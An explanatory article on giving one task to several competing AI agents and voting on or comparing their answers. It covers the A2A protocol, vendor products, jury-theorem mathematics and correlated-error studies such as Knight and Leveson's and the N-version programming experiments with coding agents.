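# Giving one task to several competing AI agents and comparing or voting on their answers

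## What is redundant delegation, and who does it?

Redundant delegation means giving the same task to two or more AI agents so that their results can be compared. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task over many steps, uses tools such as a code editor or a web search, and returns a finished piece of work. The client is the person, company or program that assigns the task, and the vendor is the company that sells the agent. Engineers have long run several copies of hardware or ordinary software and compared the results, because any one copy may be wrong. A client can now easily give a task to agents from competing vendors, but usually learns very little about how any of them did the work.

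Suppose a company bills its customers in several currencies and needs a small program that converts an invoice total and rounds it to the cent. It sends the same written description to three vendors and gets back three programs, which agree on nearly every amount. When an amount falls exactly between two cents, such as 2.345 euros, two of them give 2.35 and the third gives 2.34, because it rounds ties to the even digit, which is also an accepted convention. The description didn't say how to round ties, and the company would not have learned this from a single program. But the two-to-one majority doesn't settle which rule the company's contracts require.

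### What the client sees

The company could do all this by pasting its description into three websites. Software that hands out tasks on its own needs a common way to reach agents from different firms, and one widely backed standard for this is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Since August 2026 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also looks after the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and databases. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that over 150 organisations back the standard, though this figure doesn't show how many clients use it. In November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was a release candidate (Rijo, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, 2026).

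An exchange under A2A begins when the client fetches a vendor's Agent Card, a small file that lists the agent's name, provider and skills and explains how to log in. The client then sends a message, which may contain text, files or structured data. The remote agent can answer a simple request at once with a message. For anything longer, it opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier, and the client follows the task by asking for its status, keeping a connection open or registering an address for notifications. When the work is done, the client receives one or more artifacts. A2A Protocol's *Key Concepts* distinguishes artifacts, which are deliverables such as a document, an image or a table of data, from the messages exchanged during the work.

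The client sees little beyond that. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents work together on the basis of declared capabilities and exchanged information and need not share "their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the client cannot see the remote agent's tools, memory, plan or model. Such an agent is called an opaque agent. Not knowing the model matters a good deal when comparing answers, because two vendors may sell the same underlying model in different wrappers. Unless one of them discloses this, a client who gets matching answers cannot tell whether they came from two models or one.

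Opacity also makes the work hard to check. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, moved three specialised agents behind A2A and found that the protocol did not carry enough provenance (the record of where an answer came from) for a second person to verify an answer. They reported this in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. This is one team's experience, and the team would choose A2A again, but it helps explain the appeal of redundancy. A client that cannot inspect how an agent reached its answer can at least give the same task to another agent.

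Version 1.0 of A2A defines eleven operations, for purposes such as sending messages and managing tasks, but none of them sends one task to several agents or compares their artifacts. A client that wants three attempts has to open three separate tasks and compare the results itself. The developers seem to have intended this, since A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, a page of its 2025 documentation, calls the client "the real judge" of what counts as an acceptable result.

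Three tasks may not produce three results. A task can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and it can also pause while the agent waits for more information or login details. If one vendor asks how to round ties and the company answers only that vendor, the three agents are no longer doing the same task, and the extra answer may account for a difference between their programs. A client also cannot count on saving money by cancelling the third task once the other two agents agree, because the A2A Protocol specification does not guarantee that a cancellation request will succeed.

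### Neighbouring practices

People often group redundant delegation with other ways of getting multiple AI opinions, but the differences affect how much weight agreement between the answers deserves.

The cheapest of these is to put the same question to a single model many times. The answers vary because the model chooses its words partly at random, and the client can take the most common one. This reduces occasional errors but does much less about a mistake the model has learned, which tends to recur across samples. A model that always rounds ties upward would give the billing company ten matching programs, so the company would not find out that its description didn't say how to round ties.

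In a debate, by contrast, the agents read one another's answers and argue before settling on one. This may well improve the final answer, but their agreement no longer counts as several independent findings, because one confident agent may have persuaded the others.

In review, by contrast, only one agent attempts the task, and another looks for faults in its work. GitHub's *Pick your agent*, a post announcing that customers can use coding agents from several companies, recommends review alongside comparison. For example, a developer might have a second agent look for edge cases, or for assumptions that would break when the software has many more users. A reviewer can catch an error even if it couldn't write the correct code itself. But it starts from the first agent's interpretation of the task, so it may adopt that agent's misunderstandings.

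In redundant delegation to different vendors, each agent gets the same description and works without seeing the others' work, and the answers are compared only at the end. Whether the agents also fail independently depends partly on what each one is built from. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) treats a coding agent as a combination of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. Two of the five harnesses in the study, Gemini and OpenCode, ran Google models, though OpenCode also ran models from the Qwen family. A client who hired those two agents as competitors could therefore have been comparing answers from two Google models.

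### What to do with several results

A client with several artifacts can vote on them, select one, merge them, or treat their differences as a warning. The aggregator is the rule, program or model that turns the artifacts into one result, and what it must do depends on the use.

Voting means taking the answer that the agents return most often. The aggregator only needs to recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for a number or a yes or no. Two vendors' programs can differ on every line and still behave identically, so a client voting on code has to compare what the programs output. The client also has to decide how many votes an answer needs. If five vendors return 2.35, 2.35, 2.34, 2.30 and 2.40, then 2.35 has a plurality (the most votes) but not a majority (at least three of the five). A client who requires a majority gets no answer, while one who accepts a plurality gets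 2.35, even though most of the agents gave a different answer.

When the client selects, it keeps one answer whole and discards the rest, using a test suite, a scoring model or its own reading. If two agents make the same mistake and the third is right, a vote picks the mistake, but a good test could still pick the third answer. No selector can beat the any-correct ceiling, which is the share of tasks on which at least one agent in the pool is right, and a real selector falls below it whenever it picks a wrong answer over a right one. Selection therefore depends on a good test, and a client with a very good one may need fewer agents.

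Merging combines parts of several agents' answers into a new one. It is the only one of the four uses that can produce a result better than every individual answer. It suits research reports, where one agent may find a court case that another missed. However, a merged report can include errors from any of its sources, and a program that combines one vendor's currency table with another's rounding rule is one that no vendor has run. Methods for merging reports also have to handle sources that never say quite the same thing.

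In the fourth use, the client accepts the results if they match and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger checker, which is called escalation. This is clearly the best use of the billing company's three programs, because they round 2.345 differently and only the company can say which rule applies. The comparison misses shared errors, where all the agents make the same mistake. If all three programs had rounded ties upward when the contracts required the other rule, their results would have matched and nobody would have checked them.

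Clients can combine these uses, for instance by accepting unanimous answers and escalating the rest. The uses also differ in how much they require of the vendors. Voting fails when more agents share a mistake than are right. Selection works as long as one agent is right. A warning requires only that one agent differ from the others, even if that agent is also wrong.

### From hardware to software

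Voting is the oldest of these uses in engineering. In triple redundancy, three identical hardware units compute the same value, and a voting circuit passes on whatever value at least two of them produce. This protects against physical faults because a worn part or a stray burst of radiation usually affects only one unit.

Running several copies of a program doesn't protect against bugs, because a bug is a design flaw present in every copy. Three copies fail on the same input, and the voter passes on their unanimous wrong answer. In the 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed a way around this called N-version programming. As Ron and colleagues describe it, N separate teams each write a program from the same requirements document, all N versions run side by side on every input, and a majority vote or other consensus rule determines the output. Avizienis later argued that if the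 versions fail independently and rarely, the probability that a majority fails shrinks exponentially as N grows.

The approach depends on the versions failing independently, but in a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs written by people who never spoke to each other failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The approach was also expensive, because each extra version took another team of programmers. Coding agents remove most of that cost. Ron and colleagues point out that it is now straightforward to generate many versions of a program while varying the agent, the model and the programming language.

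Redundant delegation usually differs from classical N-version programming in how long the competing versions are kept. In N-version programming, all the versions stay in service, and a voter compares their outputs for as long as the system runs. A client who asks three agents to fix a bug normally compares the three patches once, keeps one and deletes the others. If an input triggers a fault in the chosen patch a month later, no other version is running that could reveal the error.

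Machine learning adopted the same idea in ensembles, which are groups of trained models whose predictions a developer averages or puts to a vote. Developers usually make the members differ on purpose by training them on different samples of the data or by different methods. In one way, an ensemble is closer to redundant delegation than a set of handwritten programs is, because its members are learned models. But an ensemble's members all answer in the same format, and its developer can measure each one on cases with known answers and give the better ones more weight. A client of several vendors gets work in different formats from agents it cannot inspect, and often has no known answer to measure that work against.

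### Products that compare vendors

GitHub, Perplexity and Microsoft all offer some form of redundant delegation, and in none of the three do the published descriptions include a vote.

GitHub's Agent HQ lets a developer assign one coding task to GitHub's own Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and compare their solutions. The task is typically an issue, a written description of a bug or a wanted feature. Each agent submits its changes as a draft pull request, a proposed change that someone must approve before it enters the code. According to GitHub's documentation, a third-party agent asks the user for a review when it finishes, and GitHub scans its code for security flaws, leaked passwords and vulnerable components. The scan checks each patch separately, and people have to read and compare the patches themselves. Each session also draws on the customer's paid allowance, so running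 three agents uses three sessions' worth of credits.

The agents in Agent HQ are less opaque than A2A allows. Users can choose a third-party agent's model from a list, with Claude models for the Claude agent and GPT models for Codex, so they can make sure that two attempts use different models. GitHub also says that comparing attempts can help find problems earlier, but its post gives no measurements of how often it does.

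Perplexity, whose main product answers questions from web searches, introduced a feature called Model Council in February 2026, at first on the web for subscribers to its Max plan. According to the trade outlet CIOL, the feature sends a query to three models at once, for example Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0. A separate model, the synthesiser, then reads the three responses, resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single answer that marks where the models agreed and disagreed. CIOL does not say whether users can also read the three original answers. Without them, a reader cannot tell if the synthesiser has settled a conflict the wrong way or reported agreement where the answers differed in some detail.

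Microsoft has a feature with the same name in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes research reports from the web and a user's work files. It is open only to customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme for experimental features, and an administrator has to allow Anthropic's models first. The feature runs the same question through a GPT agent and a Claude agent at the same time, keeps both reports in full, and adds a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each alone contributes. The user then chooses one report or combines them. Microsoft says that this lets people choose with more confidence, but whether that confidence is justified depends on how independent the two reports are. Both agents work inside one product, and if both read the same mistaken document, the summary may list its mistake as a point of agreement. Where the reports diverge,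 there is no third report to break the tie, so the reader has to go back to the full texts and decide.

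## When does a majority vote beat the best single voter?

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, covers a choice between two options, only one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, that this probability is above one half, and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a majority vote is right more often than any single voter, each extra pair of voters makes it more reliable, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

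For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) points out that five such agents reach 94.2% and thirteen pass 99%.

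The theorem needs p to be above one half because only then does adding voters make the majority more accurate. Suppose two voters join an odd-sized group. They can change the result only if the group has split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. In such a split, the other votes cancel out and one voter decides, so the majority is right with probability p. The newcomers then correct a wrong majority with probability (1 − p) × p² and overturn a right one with probability p × (1 − p)². The first is larger only if p is above one half. Below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. Three agents that are each right 40% of the time give a right majority only 35.2% of the time, five give one 31.7% of the time, and the figure falls towards zero as more join.

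With more than two possible answers, weak voters can do better than this, because their wrong answers may differ. If five agents are each right 40% of the time and no two wrong answers match, the plurality is right whenever at least two agents are, which happens 66.3% of the time. But if the agents all tend to give the same wrong answer, this advantage disappears and the two-option figures apply again.

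### Voters of unequal ability

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best voter when the agents are not equally good, and they rarely are. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, all independently. All three are right in 32.4% of tasks, the best agent and exactly one of the others in 43.2%, and only the two weaker ones in 3.6%. The majority is therefore right 79.2% of the time, so the client would do better to use the best agent alone. The vote does worse because the two weaker agents outvote the best one in 18% of tasks, and the best one is right in four out of five of those.

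A client who knows the three accuracies can do better by weighting the votes. Suppose that both options are equally likely before anyone votes. A vote from an agent with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p/(1 − p), because a right vote is that many times likelier than a wrong one. If the agents err independently, these factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is to give each agent the weight

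w = log(p/(1 − p))

and choose the answer with the larger total. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved this in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and so did Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. An agent that is right half the time gets no weight. One that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, since its vote is evidence for the other answer.

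In the example, the best agent's vote carries odds of 9 to 1, and each of the others' carries 1.5 to 1. When both of the others disagree with the best agent, their combined odds of 2.25 to 1 are lower than its 9 to 1 (in natural logarithms, 0.82 against 2.20). The optimal rule therefore always follows the best agent and is right 90% of the time, so a client who uses it gains no accuracy by paying the other two.

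*Are Two Better than One?*, by Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, gives a simple test for three voters. Simple majority beats following the best voter if the weights of any two voters add up to more than the weight of the third, where a voter's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. Two agents at 75% exactly balance one at 90%, because their odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1. If the two weaker agents were right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 92.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the best agent alone.

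Weaker voters can still help. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan consider a group whose members are all right 70% of the time, and add one voter at 60% and another at 65%. The average ability falls, but the majority becomes more reliable whatever the size of the original group, because the two new voters' combined weight exceeds that of any existing member. Voters who would harm a simple majority vote can also help if votes are weighted. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. The best voter alone is right 90% of the time and a simple majority 87.7%, but a weighted vote reaches 92.7%. The weighted vote follows the two strong voters when they agree and lets the three weak ones break the tie when they don't.

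The same arithmetic shows how likely the winning answer is to be right for a particular vote count. Among equally good, independent voters, opposing votes cancel, so only the margin matters. If three agents are each right 80% of the time, the odds that a unanimous answer is right are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5%. The odds for a two-to-one majority are 4 to 1, or 80%, the same as for a single agent. The billing company's two-to-one vote on rounding was therefore no better evidence for 2.35 than a single program's answer.

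Tests on real models suggest that a simple majority vote often fails to beat the group's best member. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested 30 language models on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and analysed the 356 questions for which every model gave a readable answer. The majority vote beat the best member in 9.98% of the 4,060 possible groups of three. In every group, however, the best model missed some questions that another member got right, so a method that always picked the correct answer when any member gave it would have beaten the best model.

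Picking the best model after seeing all the scores gives it an unfair advantage, since part of its lead may be luck. Kim therefore also picked each group's best model on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, which is closer to a real client's position. The vote won in 18.71% of groups. This figure probably still underestimates how often a well-chosen panel's vote would win, because the groups mixed strong and weak models freely and Kim had to drop the questions on which the models disagreed most.

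### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

To set the optimal weights, the client must know how accurate each agent is, but it has no right answers to check them against. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate accuracy without right answers. Their interest was in medical records, where several clinicians may give different answers about the same patient and nobody knows which is true.

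Their method starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority's answer in each case. It treats that guess as correct and estimates how often each clinician errs. It then uses those error rates to weight the clinicians' votes and make a better guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. The method also estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, which matters when an agent often misses security flaws but rarely reports one that isn't there.

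Patterns of agreement make this possible, and with three agents and two options the calculation fits on a few lines. Let d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for an agent that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. If two agents err independently, they agree with probability (1 + d₁d₂)/2. In the example with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the values of d are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The best agent agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. A client who sees only these rates can work backwards:

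d₁² = (d₁d₂) × (d₁d₃) / (d₂d₃) = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

This gives d₁ = 0.8, or an accuracy of 90%, without any known answers. The client still has to assume that the agents are right more often than wrong, because agents that were wrong 90%, 60% and 60% of the time would agree at the same rates. The method also needs about 2,500 tasks to measure a 52% agreement rate to within one percentage point, so it doesn't help a company that wants one program written.

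Grofman and colleagues describe a simpler method, which they present as a way to mark a true-or-false exam without an answer key. The client scores each voter by how often it sides with the majority, then subtracts one half to get an approximate weight. The three agents above score 82%, 76% and 76%, which ranks them correctly but puts their weights too close together. The two weaker agents, at 0.26 each, together still outweigh the best one at 0.32, so the weighted vote gives the same result as the simple majority it was meant to improve on.

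Shared errors do much more harm. Suppose the two weaker vendors sell the same underlying model and always return the same answer, while each still agrees with the best agent 58% of the time. The formula gives d₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 1, so the client concludes that the best agent is right only 58% of the time and that the other two are always right. A method that infers accuracy from agreement can't distinguish agents that agree because both are right from agents that agree because they run the same model. The surest remedy is to check some tasks by hand, which would quickly show the client that the identical pair is wrong 40% of the time.

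### When one cause misleads every voter

Two agents can make the same mistake without any contact between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes causal independence, where no vote influences another, from probabilistic independence, which Condorcet's theorem requires. Secret voting ensures the first but not the second, because voters who share evidence, concepts or working conditions tend to be right or wrong together. Agents working in isolation on the same task share at least its description, so any error or gap in it affects them all. How often models from different vendors make the same errors has to be measured.

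Majority voting helps less when agents' errors share a cause. If three agents each err on 20% of tasks, and half of those errors come from a cause that makes all three err together, that cause occurs in 10% of tasks. In the other 90%, each agent errs independently with probability 1/9, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, and at least two of the three err with probability 25/729, or about 3.4%. The majority is therefore wrong in 10% + 0.9 × 3.4% = 13.1% of tasks, compared with 10.4% if all the errors were independent.

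Adding agents can reduce errors only on tasks the common cause doesn't affect, because on the others all the agents give the same wrong answer. The majority errs 11.0% of the time with five agents and 10.4% with seven, so seven agents with the common cause do about as well as three without it. No number of agents gets the error below 10%.

The common cause reduces the value of a unanimous vote even more. Without it, three matching answers are right 98.5% of the time, as calculated above, but with it, only 86.2%. A two-to-one vote is then right slightly more often, 88.9% of the time, because the agents split only when the common cause is absent. This reversal depends on the cause misleading every agent in the same way every time. But in this example, a client who treats unanimous answers as nearly certain and checks only the split votes would be checking the safer cases.

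Jury theorems can allow for common causes by assuming only that voters err independently once the circumstances of the task are fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is plausible only if the circumstances include everything the voters share, such as a misleading document. But then most voters will be wrong in some circumstances, which violates Condorcet's other assumption. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann's version allows for such circumstances, so even a very large group isn't certain to be right. Its majority is right as often as the circumstances favour the right answer, plus half of the cases in which they favour neither answer. In the example, they favour the right answer in 90% of tasks, so the error can't fall below 10%.

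Grofman and colleagues model a different kind of dependence, in which each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader. If the leader and the voters are each right 60% of the time on their own, but voters copy the leader on a fifth of their votes, the majority of a large group is right only as often as the leader. When the leader is wrong, copying lowers the voters' accuracy from 60% to 48%, so the majority is wrong too. Agents that rely on the same web page for an answer may well behave this way.

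The model also gives a rule for discounting votes that match. Suppose agents are right 80% of the time when they work independently but copy a leader on half of their tasks. The leader's vote multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 4, but each further matching vote multiplies them by only 1.5. Three matching answers then give odds of 9 to 1 (90%), compared with 64 to 1 (98.5%) if the agents had worked independently.

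If the client knows which agents are likely to err together, Shapley and Grofman suggest putting them in one bloc. The client finds the best way to combine the votes inside each bloc, treats the result as a single voter, and applies the log-odds weights to the blocs. This is close to the best possible rule as long as errors in different blocs are nearly independent. If the client can find out that two vendors sell the same model, those vendors would share one vote.

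### A model with graded correlation

A common cause that either strikes or doesn't is a crude picture. Some tasks are slightly confusing and others very confusing, and agents may be more or less alike in how they respond. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a model with a smooth scale. They give each language model a hidden score on each task:

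Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

U is a random number that all the models share for that task, which can stand for how easy the task is, and ξ is a random number particular to each model. Both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between any two models' scores is then ρ. A model errs when its score falls below Φ⁻¹(e), where e is the model's average error rate, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

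When ρ is above zero, the error of a very large group follows from U alone. The individual terms average out, and most of the models err exactly when √ρ × U is below the threshold. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ)

Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the votes can beat this limit. Adding voters stops helping once the only errors left are the ones the voters share. The limits below follow from the formula.

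| Correlation ρ of the hidden scores | Limit when each voter errs 20% of the time | Limit when each voter errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 11.7% | 3.5% |
| 0.8 | 17.3% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of voters removes less than half of the errors when each agent is wrong 20% of the time, but about two thirds when each is wrong 10% of the time. Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' hidden scores, which is usually higher than the correlation between their errors.

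Turkmen and colleagues tested their model on true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions, using twelve language models. The average fitted ρ was 0.55, and simulated errors closely matched how often several language models failed together. The best vote in their tests used five models chosen for how much each added to the others, and it was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for a vote of the five most accurate models. The strongest single model was wrong 16.9% of the time in one of their runs, so using five models instead of one improved accuracy little or not at all.

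The political scientist Krishna Ladha studied correlated votes more generally in the 1990s. As Lundberg (2017) summarises his 1992 result, Condorcet's conclusion survives as long as the average correlation between voters goes to zero as the group grows. The reason lies in how much the share of right votes varies from task to task. For n voters with accuracy p and an average correlation r between their errors, the variance of that share is

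p(1 − p) × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

If r shrinks to zero as voters are added, so does the variance. The share of correct votes then approaches p, which is above one half, so the majority is almost always right. If r stays at 0.3 however many voters join, the variance never falls below 0.3 × p(1 − p), and most voters may still be wrong on some tasks. Ladha later showed that less correlated voters can make better majority decisions.

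The condition on r is hard for a client to meet. A hundred vendors that resell three models are at best three independent voters, and if sixty of them sell the same model, that model's answer wins every vote. Adding vendors lowers the average correlation only if they use new models, and only a limited number of companies train models good enough to include.

### Tasks of uneven difficulty

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that programs can fail together even if their programmers share nothing beyond the task. They wanted to explain why N-version programming was less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. They imagined a large population of programs that might be written to one specification, and defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Two programs drawn at random from this population fail independently on any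 particular input, so both fail with probability θ² on an input with difficulty θ.

Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is the mean of θ². The mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If the programs failed independently, there would be only the first term. A variance can't be negative, so two programs from the same population fail together at least as often as independence implies, and more often unless every input is equally hard. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. This can happen without any contact between the teams, and it is one possible explanation for the joint failures that Knight and Leveson found in 1986.

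Suppose each agent fails on 10% of easy tasks, which make up 80% of the total, and on 60% of hard tasks, which make up the rest. Each agent's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. Two agents both fail on 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 8% of tasks, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote of three agents is wrong on 15.2% of tasks, compared with 10.4% if their errors were independent.

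Beyond five agents, adding voters raises the error rate, from 14.3% with five to 14.4% with seven and 14.7% with nine. On easy tasks, extra voters remove errors, but there are few left to remove. On hard tasks, the voters are right less than half the time, so by Condorcet's theorem a larger group is more likely to be wrong. As the group grows, its error rate climbs back to 20%, the same as a single agent's. Eckhardt and Lee asked whether there might be a best number of versions, beyond which adding more would do harm.

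A simple majority can even be worse than one agent. If agents are always right on 60% of tasks and right only 25% of the time on the other 40%, each is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right only 66.3% of the time. A client who measures only each agent's average accuracy and assumes their errors are independent would expect 78.4%. To know whether voting will help, the client needs to know how often a task is so hard that most agents get it wrong.

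Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller replied to this argument in 1989. Eckhardt and Lee had drawn every program from one population, whereas a client could require teams to work by different methods, and what is difficult for one method may be easy for another. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the probability that a program from each fails is

P(both fail) = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

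The covariance measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case two programs can fail together less often than if they were independent.

Suppose again that 20% of tasks are hard for each method, with the same error rates as before, but that it is a different 20% for each. An agent using method A and one using method B both fail on 3% of tasks, compared with 8% for two agents using the same method and 4% under independence. If a third method's hard tasks overlap with neither of the others', a majority vote of the three is wrong on 8.2% of tasks, which is below the 10.4% that Condorcet's formula gives. Each agent is only as accurate as before, but the vote is wrong little more than half as often as a vote of three agents using one method.

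Littlewood and Miller also gave a reason to mix methods when the client can't measure the covariance. 2θ_A × θ_B is never more than θ_A² + θ_B², so, averaged over all inputs, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. If the client has no reason to prefer AA or BB, a mixed pair is the better choice. The argument is weaker when one method is known to be much worse, since two agents using the better method may then fail together less often than a mixed pair.

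Agents from different vendors may still use similar methods and struggle with the same tasks, because their models may be trained on much the same text and given much the same tools. Varying the programming language as well, as Ron and colleagues did, comes closer to what Littlewood and Miller had in mind, though it doesn't guarantee that the hard tasks will differ. A client can also ask for different approaches, for example by having one agent calculate a total from the invoices and another from the bank records. A badly scanned invoice would then be unlikely to cause problems for both agents, but an ambiguous definition of the total would still be hard for both.

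## Do agents from different vendors make the same mistakes?

Agents from different vendors make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Using different underlying models reduces the overlap, but usually not enough for a majority vote to beat the best single agent. Researchers have measured the overlap on programs, which they can run on millions of inputs, and on multiple-choice questions, which come with an answer key.

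### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

In a classic 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same Pascal program without talking to one another. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. It received radar readings as points on a plane, checked 15 geometric conditions, and combined the results into 241 true-or-false values, including the launch decision.

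All 27 programs first passed a required test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran them on the same million random inputs, counting a failure whenever any of a program's 241 values differed from a reference program's.

To test independence, they counted the inputs on which two or more programs failed and compared that number with what chance would produce. Suppose program i fails on a share pᵢ of inputs. If the failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

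P₀ = Π (1 − pᵢ)

and the probability that exactly one program fails is

P₁ = Σ pᵢ × Π (1 − pⱼ), where the product covers every program j other than i.

Over T inputs, the expected number of joint failures is then T × (1 − P₀ − P₁). The programs failed together more often than this, by a statistically significant margin. Knight and Leveson later studied the faults with Susan Brilliant and traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in particular geometric calculations.

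One experiment can refute the claim that separately written programs always fail independently, but it doesn't establish how strongly failures coincide in other settings. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study by Cai and colleagues in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner procedure greatly reduced the number of joint failures.

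### The same program from coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification, word for word, to coding agents running 23 models in five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each model attempted the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, once per language. Of these 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case screen. Among the failures, 12 produced no program, five crashed and four gave wrong outputs. If each attempt independently had a 70% chance of success, a client who made three attempts would get three usable programs only about a third of the time.

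On the million test inputs, 27 of the 48 programs made no mistakes, including all 11 from Codex. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

That comparison understates how closely the failures coincide. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, so often that it would coincide with others by chance, and it accounts for about 85 of the 115 joint failures expected if failures were independent. Without that program, the expected number falls to about 31, while the observed number is still 429.

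The counts that Ron and colleagues report exactly match a pattern in which 18 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs and two others share a further ten. The 18 include programs in all three languages, and their shared mistake concerns circles.

Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many agents computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the triangle has no angle above 90 degrees, but the circumcircle is much larger when the points lie almost in a line. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle a radius of 13. If the limit is 8, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle finds that they don't.

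Using a different vendor's harness made little difference to whether two faulty programs failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of programs that had each failed at least once. Among pairs from the same harness, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different harnesses. The rate was also 55% for pairs written in different programming languages.

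A smaller set of failures came from a question the specification left open, as with the billing company's ties. Some conditions compare an angle with a threshold, and a programmer can calculate either the angle or its complement. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires a tolerance when comparing decimals, which makes their results differ very close to the threshold. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used one method and the reference program used the other, so the study counted the Gemini programs as wrong.

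### How much did voting help?

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and took the majority output on every input. Single programs averaged 387 failures, and groups of three averaged 131. The share with no failures rose from 56% for single programs to 68% for groups, and the worst case fell from 10,469 failures to 419. They conclude that voting is worthwhile even when failures are correlated, and describe their results as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

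The circle mistake explains almost all of the 131. A group of three fails on the 419 inputs if at least two of its members come from the faulty 18. The number of such groups is

C(18, 2) × 30 + C(18, 3) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406

which is 31% of the total. Another 46 groups contain both of the programs that share ten failures. The average for a group of three is therefore (5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10)/17,296 = 130.99, the published figure to two decimal places.

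More than half of the single-program average of 387 comes from one program with 10,469 failures, which is also one of the 18 with the circle mistake. Without that program, the average falls to 173, and voting reduces that only to 123.

| | All 48 programs | Without the worst program |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures, single program | 387 | 173 |
| Average failures, vote of three | 131 | 123 |
| Reduction from voting | 66% | 29% |
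| Single programs with no failures | 56% | 57% |
| Groups of three with no failures | 68% | 70% |

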